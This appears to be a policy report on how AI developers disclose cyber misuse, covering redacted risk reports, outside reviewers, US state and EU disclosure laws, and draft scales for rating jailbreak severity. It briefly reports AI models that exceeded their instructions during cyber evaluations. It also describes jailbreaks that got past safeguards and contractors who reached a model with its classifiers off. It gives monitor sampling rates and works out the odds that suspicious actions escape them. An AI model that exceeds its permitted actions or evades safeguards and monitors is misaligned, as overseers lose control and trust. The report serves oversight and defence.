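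An attacker who uses a customer's stolen key hides among that customer's normal requests, and the developer may attribute the activity to the wrong party. The French-speaking activist deliberately hid this way for a month. A study that counts banned accounts will probably miss many such attackers.

Attackers still wanted closed models in 2026. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, had suspected that GTG-1002 wanted publicity, because she found it so odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American model. The Russian espionage group's use of Claude months later suggests a simpler explanation, that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. But Anthropic's reports cannot show how many attackers have stopped using its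 models, because they no longer appear in its logs.

### What to share privately, and with whom

Each kind of material that is risky to publish immediately is useful to a fairly small group of people.

| Material | Who can act on it | Risk of immediate publication |
|---|---|---|
| Server addresses and malware hashes still in use | Network defenders and security companies | The attacker replaces them |
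| Prompts that got past safeguards | Other AI developers | Other attackers copy them |
| Unpatched flaws that attackers found | The software's maker | More people exploit them |
| Stolen keys and passwords | Their owners | Anyone can use them |
| Full session logs | Government investigators and external reviewers | They expose victims' data and attack methods |

As with exploits, a developer can publish much of this later. It can release server addresses once the attacker has abandoned them, and prompts once it has fixed the weakness they exploit. Indicators help defenders for less time when attackers can automatically rebuild their malware, as the Russian group did. Descriptions of behaviour, such as an account suddenly registering new devices, stay useful for longer because attackers have to change their method to avoid detection.

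Companies already share information about misuse through several channels. Anthropic notifies affected organisations and authorities and shares indicators under private agreements. OpenAI sends indicators to industry partners, and the Frontier Model Forum has a private channel for its members. Google makes indicators available to registered users, according to iAfrica. Registration gives many more defenders access than a private agreement does, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to join and check whether their own servers are listed.

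Small organisations may not belong to any of these private sharing networks, and independent researchers cannot check claims against evidence that is shared only privately. The essay on visibility proposes that governments set up an exchange to combine signals from AI developers, cloud companies and others in the public interest. This would help most with attackers who divide their work among several models. But companies hold the data and now share it when it suits them, so a voluntary exchange would include only the cases they chose to share.

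Developers could make private sharing easier to judge by publishing its results. For GTG-1002, Anthropic could have said how many organisations received the indicators and how many found a match in their networks. If, say, 500 had searched and 12 had found a match, readers would have had outside evidence of the campaign, and defenders would have known whether the indicators were worth requesting.

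## Redacted risk reports and the reviewers who see the full text

A developer can also show its withheld evidence to an outside reviewer, who then publishes a judgement on it. Anthropic has tried this with its risk reports, long documents in which it argues for an estimate of the overall danger its models pose. The reports show how redaction and review can work in practice, but they do not assess cyber misuse.

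### Where Anthropic makes its cyber argument

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research, production of known chemical or biological weapons, and production of novel ones. These match the thresholds in the company's scaling policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The July version of that policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview might cause harm on its own and explicitly excludes intentional misuse.

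The August report also leaves out cyber misuse, although hacking affected one of its ratings. Anthropic raised the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after what it called "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The models in those incidents exceeded their instructions, but no criminal was using them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the newsletter writer thezvi finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

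Anthropic makes its argument about cyber risk in system cards, in posts such as the one on Mythos Preview's software flaws, and in its reports on misuse. Its transparency page also lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026), and the February report leaves legal definitions of catastrophic risk to separate documents of that kind. Readers have to assemble the cyber argument from these sources, while the risk reports combine a model's abilities, the safeguards and an overall rating in one argument. A cyber report could follow the same procedure, with some changes.

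### What Anthropic redacts

In the April wording, Anthropic redacts text that "would increase misuse-related risk" and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The first category used to be narrower. In the pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic (2025) limited it to text that would "directly" increase the risk of misuse, and kept that word in a February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had dropped the word by April. This may have been careless editing, but the new wording covers more text.

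Only the commercial ground takes the public's interest into account. Under the misuse ground, Anthropic can remove a passage that raises the risk slightly, even if readers lose a great deal. This probably matters little in a report on misaligned models, where few passages would help a criminal. In a cyber report, the misuse ground could cover most of the evidence, since almost any detail about attacks or safeguards might help an attacker. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard has the same weakness.

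The two grounds also leave out two common reasons for withholding cyber evidence, which are that publishing it could spoil a test or expose a confidential source. The scaling policy partly covers sources, because it gives details about partner organisations as an example of what redactions protect. The April wording also sets no dates for restoring text about flaws that have since been patched, which a cyber report would need.

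Anthropic marks some redactions in footnotes. One in the April report reads "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection" and applies to two places in a discussion of earlier models. Readers learn where text is missing and why, but not how much. The February report's contents page lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", between appendices on protection levels and on the security of model weights. Even a vague title would have helped readers judge whether the missing material could affect the conclusions.

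Anthropic's technical employees and its Stress-Testing Team, which reviews the reports, can read the text redacted from them. An employee who thinks a redaction hides something embarrassing can therefore object. In February, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Some external reviewers also get the full text, and Anthropic asks both them and the internal reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

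Anthropic also gave one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model judged the section it reviewed largely faithful, but wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, instead of describing it more abstractly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without the incident.

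A model trained by Anthropic is not an independent reviewer, and its review acknowledged the conflict of interest. Its criticisms are still more credible than its praise, because they count against Anthropic, which chose to publish them. They also give an outside reviewer something specific to check. The review disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. The STREAM checklist calls for developers to report this kind of disagreement.

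### What METR saw and published

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its first review accompanied *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published as practice for later obligations. METR then reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what METR received for that review: a version with five passages that the public could not read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

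METR has praised Anthropic's openness about its redactions as a major improvement in how developers treat outside reviewers, which is a judgement about procedure. A reviewer can also help readers assess the redacted content without revealing it, by saying whether each redaction was justified and whether the missing text strengthens or weakens the developer's conclusion.

METR was much more critical of the February risk report. It reviewed only the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, and METR objected to the number of people asked, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing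 answer as a "no". Finally, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

A small sample can make a survey result much less certain than a minor miscount does. Suppose 16 randomly chosen researchers answer a survey, and none thinks the model could replace them. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 17% of all researchers could still think so. If one of the 16 had actually left the question blank, the limit would rise only to 18%. But the miscount is still a worrying sign of how carefully Anthropic checked its numbers, and a reader who sees only the total cannot detect it.

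METR still agreed with the conclusion. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reader who saw only "the reviewer agrees" would think the report had passed. The additional evidence also came too late for the release decision. METR published its review in May, about three months after Anthropic released the model.

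METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounts for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommends the first. If a developer corrects its report in response to a review, publishing a review of the original keeps readers from thinking the original was sound. METR also tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see.

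### An error that the full text did not contain

The largest correction in the August report concerns safeguards against biological weapons, but cyber safeguards could fail in the same way. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and discuss the models' answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and the recording of flagged traffic, so nobody was alerted.

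The February report lists "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections. Contractors in effect had such an exemption, but outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic later wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. The public text gave readers no reason to suspect this. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk when it wrote the February report, and it raised its rating of that earlier risk from "very low" to "low".

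Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message sent through the platforms during those months for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

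This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the exercises. Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and The Next Web notes that a role testing the model with harmful requests would have been enough. An attacker in that role would have produced transcripts that looked like part of an exercise. Finding nothing in 30 of the 378 is compatible, at the 95% level, with about 35 bad ones in the whole group. Reading all 378 would have been little work for Anthropic, which had just scanned 133 million exchanges.

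This error arose because Anthropic had not considered the platforms, not because of redaction, so a reviewer with the complete February report would have missed the problem too. The table compares what different kinds of access could reveal.

| Error | Public text | Full text | Underlying records | Tests on running systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion based on too small a survey | Yes, if it gives the sample size | Yes | Yes | No |
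| Missing answer counted as "no" | No | Only if it lists the answers | Yes | No |
| Important incident redacted | Only that something is missing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Classifiers off for contractors | No | No | Only in raw transcripts | Yes |

An evaluator who could send a forbidden test question through every route into the model would have found the gap on the first attempt, provided Anthropic's list of routes included the contractor platforms. The same check would be valuable for cyber safeguards, because Anthropic's result that ordinary users of Opus 5.5 failed in all 50 attempted attacks applies only to the route Anthropic tested.

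An outside tip revealed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. People who work with a system can notice problems that no one would find by reading a report, so a developer should give them a way to report those problems to an outside reviewer as well as to the company.

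Anthropic also corrected its description of a test three days after publishing the April report. In a dated changelog, it clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The correction makes the result considerably narrower, and publishing it gave attackers almost no useful information.

### Investigators and embedded evaluators

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published outside reports on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. Investigating an incident differs from reviewing a risk report, where the reviewer looks for weaknesses in the developer's argument, because the victim has its own records that can contradict the developer's account. The investigators still depend on the developer for logs of what the agents did,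 so readers need to know who selected the logs and whether the developer could cut text before publication, both of which are safe to disclose.

Much can remain unclear when a developer reports on its own incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents during cyber evaluations. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test those runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents. Answering these questions would not help an attacker. The office also asked for the prompts and the models' reasoning, which Anthropic would have better grounds to redact.

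In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could ask for records that no report mentions. They could also test systems while staff are still deciding what to do with a model, which METR's review of Opus 4.6 came too late to do. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may start to share its assumptions, including those about what counts as a source of risk.

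The August report includes a small example of such work. A METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. As thezvi points out, this is less comforting than it sounds, because the known weaknesses were worse. But it is a good format for reporting on cyber safeguards, since readers learn what an outsider found without learning how to exploit it.

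The companies could make it easy to follow their progress on the pledge by publishing the number of evaluators, their start dates, the systems they can access, and whether they may publish without approval. Monthly counts of access requests and refusals would show whether the evaluators could do their work.

Cyber evaluators need riskier access than most reviewers because they test what a model can do with its safeguards reduced. Anthropic's incidents happened in environments run by outside organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices. This is reasonable, but it may exclude small research groups that cannot afford secure test environments. Those groups could still review written evidence.

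### Who chooses the reviewer, and what others can learn

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only in some circumstances. Once its models can automate AI research, the company plans to have each risk report reviewed by at least one outsider who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust did not request a review of the August report, even though the report raised one rating and corrected another.

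Approval by the Trust is better than letting the company choose alone, but the Trust is still part of Anthropic's governance. Even an unpaid reviewer can be dependent, because an organisation whose work relies on access to unreleased models has a reason to avoid offending the company that grants it. METR's criticism of the February report is good evidence that this pressure did not silence METR, though one case cannot show what other reviewers would do. A developer could reduce the pressure by agreeing to several reviews in advance, so that a reviewer who was harsh in the first would still do the second. The reviewer should also publish who paid for the work and whether the developer could change or delay the text.

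Before signing a nondisclosure agreement, the kind of contract that worried Goldstein and Sastry, a reviewer could ask for an exception that allows them to say publicly that a developer's description of the review is wrong. The reviewer could do this without revealing any redacted text.

Even a trustworthy verdict is of little use to other researchers without reasons. METR's review is useful because it explains the faults in the survey, so another developer can survey more people and offer finer answer options. METR could make most of these criticisms publicly because they concerned the method, which is rarely dangerous to disclose.

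Outsiders can sometimes improve a method without seeing any redacted text. Researchers writing for MCNAIR examined Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not pose the higher level of biological risk. To their knowledge, the newest automated test for that level was from May. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. They could tell the tests were getting old because Anthropic's system cards name and date them. Cyber researchers could do the same if developers listed their private test suites by name, date and purpose.

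The August report also contains details about safeguards that many developers would be reluctant to publish. In the passages that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic says that one of its internal monitors checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions its models take through the most common coding tools, and 0.2% of some other internal traffic that involves tools. If the sampling is random and a model takes ten suspicious actions, the monitor has a 94% chance of checking at least one of them at the first rate, but only a 2% chance at the second. Readers who saw only a reviewer's statement that monitoring was "adequate" would not learn of this difference.

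Publishing the same figures for customers' accounts would be riskier, because criminals could move to the part of the service with the least monitoring. A developer could instead give an outside reviewer the rate for each part of the service, and publish only the average and the reviewer's opinion on whether the lowest rate is high enough. Other researchers would then know what to measure in their own systems, but could not calculate an attacker's chance of escaping notice in the developer's.

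## What the law requires developers to publish and lets them withhold

Anthropic writes its own rules for redacting its risk reports, but three US states and the European Union now set legal minimums for what developers of the most powerful models publish about risk. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard.

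The similarity is partly deliberate. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The state then rewrote the act to align with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. With each new model, they also have to publish summaries of their assessments of "catastrophic risk", the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put these summaries in a system card. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about the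 model, such as its intended uses.

### Most cyber misuse falls outside the state laws

*California SB 53* (2025, reproduced by AGORA) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition.

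The definition therefore covers a model that coaches someone through building a biological weapon, but probably not one that coaches someone through a hack. People approved the main steps of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so a similar operation might fall outside the definition even if it caused billions of dollars in damage. This is arguable, because none of the laws defines "meaningful" and California's legislature listed AI-enabled hacking among the dangers it had in mind. Someone who gives an agent a target and comes back a day later has hardly supervised it. On that reading, the laws cover the fully automated attacks in OpenAI's Critical threshold but leave out most uplift to human attackers.

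The single-incident rule excludes even more. In the ransomware example based on SaferAI's model, losses totaled $1.89 billion a year, but each attack cost only $280,000, about 1/3,600 of the threshold. A self-spreading attack like NotPetya could qualify.

The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is one way to comply. Cyber offence, which includes making attacks easier for malicious people, is one of four risks that companies following the chapter must always assess. The European Commission notes that the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says they can show compliance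 in other ways. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only this chapter.

European regulators therefore learn more about cyber misuse than American regulators do, but the public may not. Developers give the full assessment to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, under the Code |
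|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Framework; summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and results | Same, but the framework must go into "detail" | Same, with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
| Regulator only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Same as New York | Full framework and model report; serious incident reports |
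| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Explaining and keeping redacted text | Describe and justify redactions; keep the original for five years | Same | Same; keep the full audit report while the model is deployed, plus five years | No duty to mark cuts in the public summary; the AI Office has the full text |
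| Who can act on an unjustified redaction | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; the auditor can report it | The Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU.

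### Leaving something out without redacting it

The state laws allow only redactions that are "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests. This is stricter than Anthropic's own rule, which allows redacting any text that would increase misuse risk. Unpatched flaws and working jailbreaks clearly fall under public safety. Private test tasks fit the list less clearly, because publishing them mainly spoils a test, although a developer could call them trade secrets. A promise of confidentiality to a business partner is not on the list, so to withhold a source's name, the developer would have to show that publishing it would endanger public safety or national security, or reveal a trade secret.

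A developer that redacts information has to describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Anthropic's footnote about "intellectual property protection" gives a justification but doesn't describe what is missing, and "[Appendix redacted]" gives neither. Both redactions would probably fall short in a document that the law required.

The larger weakness is that these rules apply to redactions, while developers only have to publish summaries. A developer can write a summary that leaves out the number of test runs or the success rate for each step of an attack. Because nothing has been redacted, the developer doesn't have to explain the omission, and the five-year rule for redacted text doesn't apply. OpenAI's Astra system card gives far more detail than the state laws appear to require, but it doesn't disclose how many real products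 the model attacked, and none of the three laws clearly requires that number.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements partly limits this freedom. If Astra had failed against most products and OpenAI had described only the successes, the attorney general could argue that the summary was misleading. OpenAI could answer that its description was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence in all three states.

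### Who can see behind a redaction

None of the state laws gives researchers, journalists or customers a way to contest a redaction. New York and Illinois explicitly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and in California only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An attorney general could argue that an unnecessary redaction makes a document non-compliant, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redaction was unnecessary.

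The original RAISE Act required a developer to give its unredacted safety protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security officials if they asked, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The rewritten act has no such clause.

Employees could still report an unjustified redaction, because California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks and tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law. The rewritten RAISE Act contains no similar protection. California's lawmakers also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. That may prove a mistake, since contractors were central to two of the failures Anthropic disclosed in August.

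The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also made assessments of internal use confidential, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have made them public. Developers now send a summary of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. This confidentiality matters for cyber risk because a company may use a capable model internally for some time before releasing it.

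Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the law requires the developer to publish, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can forbid notes or copies.

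The redaction rules are in the same part of the act as the duties the auditor checks, so the auditor can report that a redaction was unnecessary. But the audit covers compliance, not whether the risk assessment is right. An Illinois auditor might have no reason to object to the small survey that METR criticised in Anthropic's February report, unless the company's framework promised a better one.

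The developer also picks the auditor and redacts the audit report before publishing it. State officials receive the same redacted version. But the act exempts any unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain some.

Lawmakers in the other two states considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's legislature also removed an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A bill introduced in the New York Senate in May 2026 would bring back outside verification.

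### One assessment under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer assesses a new model and finds two risks:

- Someone tells the model to shut down a payment network, and it carries out the attack without further help. The developer estimates a 1% chance per year of a $4 billion loss.
- Criminals direct the model through 3,000 ransomware attacks a year, each of which costs the victim $300,000.

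The expected harm is $40 million a year from the payment network attack and $900 million from ransomware. The EU Code covers both risks, but the state laws require the developer to summarise only the payment network risk, because people direct the ransomware attacks and no single attack comes close to causing $1 billion in harm.

The table shows how much of the payment network assessment would become public, using the five layers of detail from the start of this report. The last column refers to voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

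| Layer | In this assessment | State laws | EU Code | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Critical rating; 1% chance of a $4 billion loss | In summary; the figures are optional | In summary, if publication is necessary | Yes |
| Method | Ten runs on a cyber range, then expert estimates | In outline | Little | As much as is safe |
| Data sources | The range, expert interviews, a government partner | The extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Little | As much as is safe |
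| Parameter values | 3 of 10 attacks completed; success rate at each step | Results in summary; no specific numbers | High-level results | Results, probably without the rates for each step |
| Raw items | Transcripts and a working exploit | No | No | No |

The developer could comply with the state laws by publishing a sentence like "Tests showed that the model can complete some attacks on simulated networks." Readers would learn the conclusion but not whether the model succeeded in three runs out of ten or three out of a hundred.

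New York could close this gap without passing another law, because its act lets the state's new AI office consider further publication requirements. For example, the office could ask for the number of runs, the computing budget and whether safeguards were on.

### Voluntary guidance and the White House accord

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, fits cyber misuse much better than the state laws. It covers deliberate misuse, including offensive cyberattacks, whether or not a person directs each step. It recommends that developers regularly publish their test methods and results in as much detail as they can without endangering public safety. It also recommends that they describe their safeguards in as much detail as they can without making them ineffective. A developer following the NIST draft therefore needs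 a reason to omit details, but usually doesn't under the state laws, which require only a summary.

The draft also recommends sharing threat profiles, its term for threat models, with other companies and the public unless the details are classified or highly sensitive. It recommends that developers send verified reports of misuse to incident databases and other developers, but it marks a summary of the possible limitations of their tests and safeguards "for internal use".

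The Institute, which was part of NIST, released the text in January 2025 as a second draft for public comment. That same month, President Trump revoked an executive order on which the draft was partly based, and the government renamed the Institute a few months later. Nobody has to follow the draft, but guidance of this kind could still become legally binding. The state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks, and they penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. A large developer that promised in its framework to follow NIST's advice on disclosure could therefore be penalised for not following it.

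The White House accord of September 2026, which is also non-binding, provides for an external auditor. How much the auditor adds will depend on what it can see and publish. Illinois lets developers comply with its act by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires comparable independent audits. A voluntary accord probably wouldn't qualify.

### Too many exceptions, or too much disclosure

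Regulators have had little time to enforce these rules. California's law has applied for less than a year, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026. Official state reports will also reveal little about redaction, because they will contain anonymised totals of safety incidents and none of the three state laws requires them to give the number of redactions or the grounds for them. California's first yearly report is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

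One criticism of the laws is that their exceptions are too broad. The trade secrets exception is the easiest to attack, because it doesn't require anyone to weigh the secret against the public's interest in knowing it. A developer could call its prompting techniques, test design or monitoring rates trade secrets, and an outsider could not check whether they were. But narrowing the exceptions would achieve little by itself, because a developer can already leave most details out of a summary without relying on an exception.

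The opposite criticism is that mandatory publication helps attackers. California's legislature accepted a version of this argument when it found that releasing incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep those documents confidential, at least for a time, but a weak argument against the public summaries, which don't have to include exploits, detection rules or success rates for each step.

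Mandatory publication may also make developers less candid. A large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. A company that completes eight test runs after promising ten has broken the law, but it probably wouldn't have if it had promised only "appropriate testing". Specific minimums from a regulator would reduce the advantage of being vague, since every developer would have to report the same things.

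If every developer gave a state regulator its full assessments, the regulator's office would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. On-site reviews, which Illinois allows for auditors, would reduce this danger because an official could read the redacted passages at the company and record only whether each redaction was justified.

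## Public comment on shared rating methods

Rules requiring every developer to report the same things work best if developers also measure those things the same way. In 2026, AI companies published two draft methods for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks and asked outsiders to criticise the drafts.

The first draft followed a dispute over a jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Amazon researchers allegedly got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had it identify software flaws and write exploit code. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide. It then reported that several weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. The government and the company had no agreed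 way to rate the jailbreak's severity.

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Developers will probably need such a scale for a long time. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. If new jailbreaks keep appearing, developers will have to keep deciding which to fix first.

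### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
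- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

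Adding scores makes sense on a scale like this if each point multiplies the risk by a fixed factor. For example, if every point tripled the risk, two points on one axis and one on another would make it 3² × 3 = 27 times as high. Adding doesn't work for a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new, because the risk should then be zero whatever the other scores are. Anthropic handles this case by assigning CJS-0 and stopping there whenever capability gain is zero.

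The total score sets a minimum level, which raters can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. This keeps a developer from arguing a rating down after the scoring, but the developer can still give low scores to begin with.

Capability gain depends on when the rater measures it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used Java software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell at that time would have given attackers something no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

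The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would score close to zero by this standard if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right. The standard may still be good, but Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from it. A reader of a low rating therefore needs to know which other models and tools the rater tried, and how hard the rater worked to get results from them.

### The Forum's version

In November, the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, with comments open until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

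| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks about as capable as the model could manage without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
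| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

A universal jailbreak would score high for scope. CNAS (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", an early prompt that users could add to almost any request to make ChatGPT answer it.

The components fall into two categories, severity and likelihood. Raters add the two category scores to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a minimum and maximum rating, so raters cannot give a high rating to a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new, even if it is easy to find and use.

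An invented case shows why the ceiling matters. A jailbreak helps skilled attackers clearly more than free tools do, but less than the model could without safeguards. It works on several related tasks within one category of attack, and the user sometimes has to guide the model. The testers who found it spent a large budget. Later someone posts it online, and later still a free model becomes equally capable. The scores of 1 and 2 are judgements about points between the two ends of each scale.

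| | When found | After someone posts it | After a free model catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 12** | 5 | 8 | 6 |

In the last column, the jailbreak no longer helps anyone, but its total is higher than when the testers found it. The ceiling corrects this by keeping the rating at the lowest level. In the first two columns, the final rating depends on the cut-offs between ratings and on how tightly a capability gain of 2 limits the rating. Commenters can examine both choices without seeing a jailbreak.

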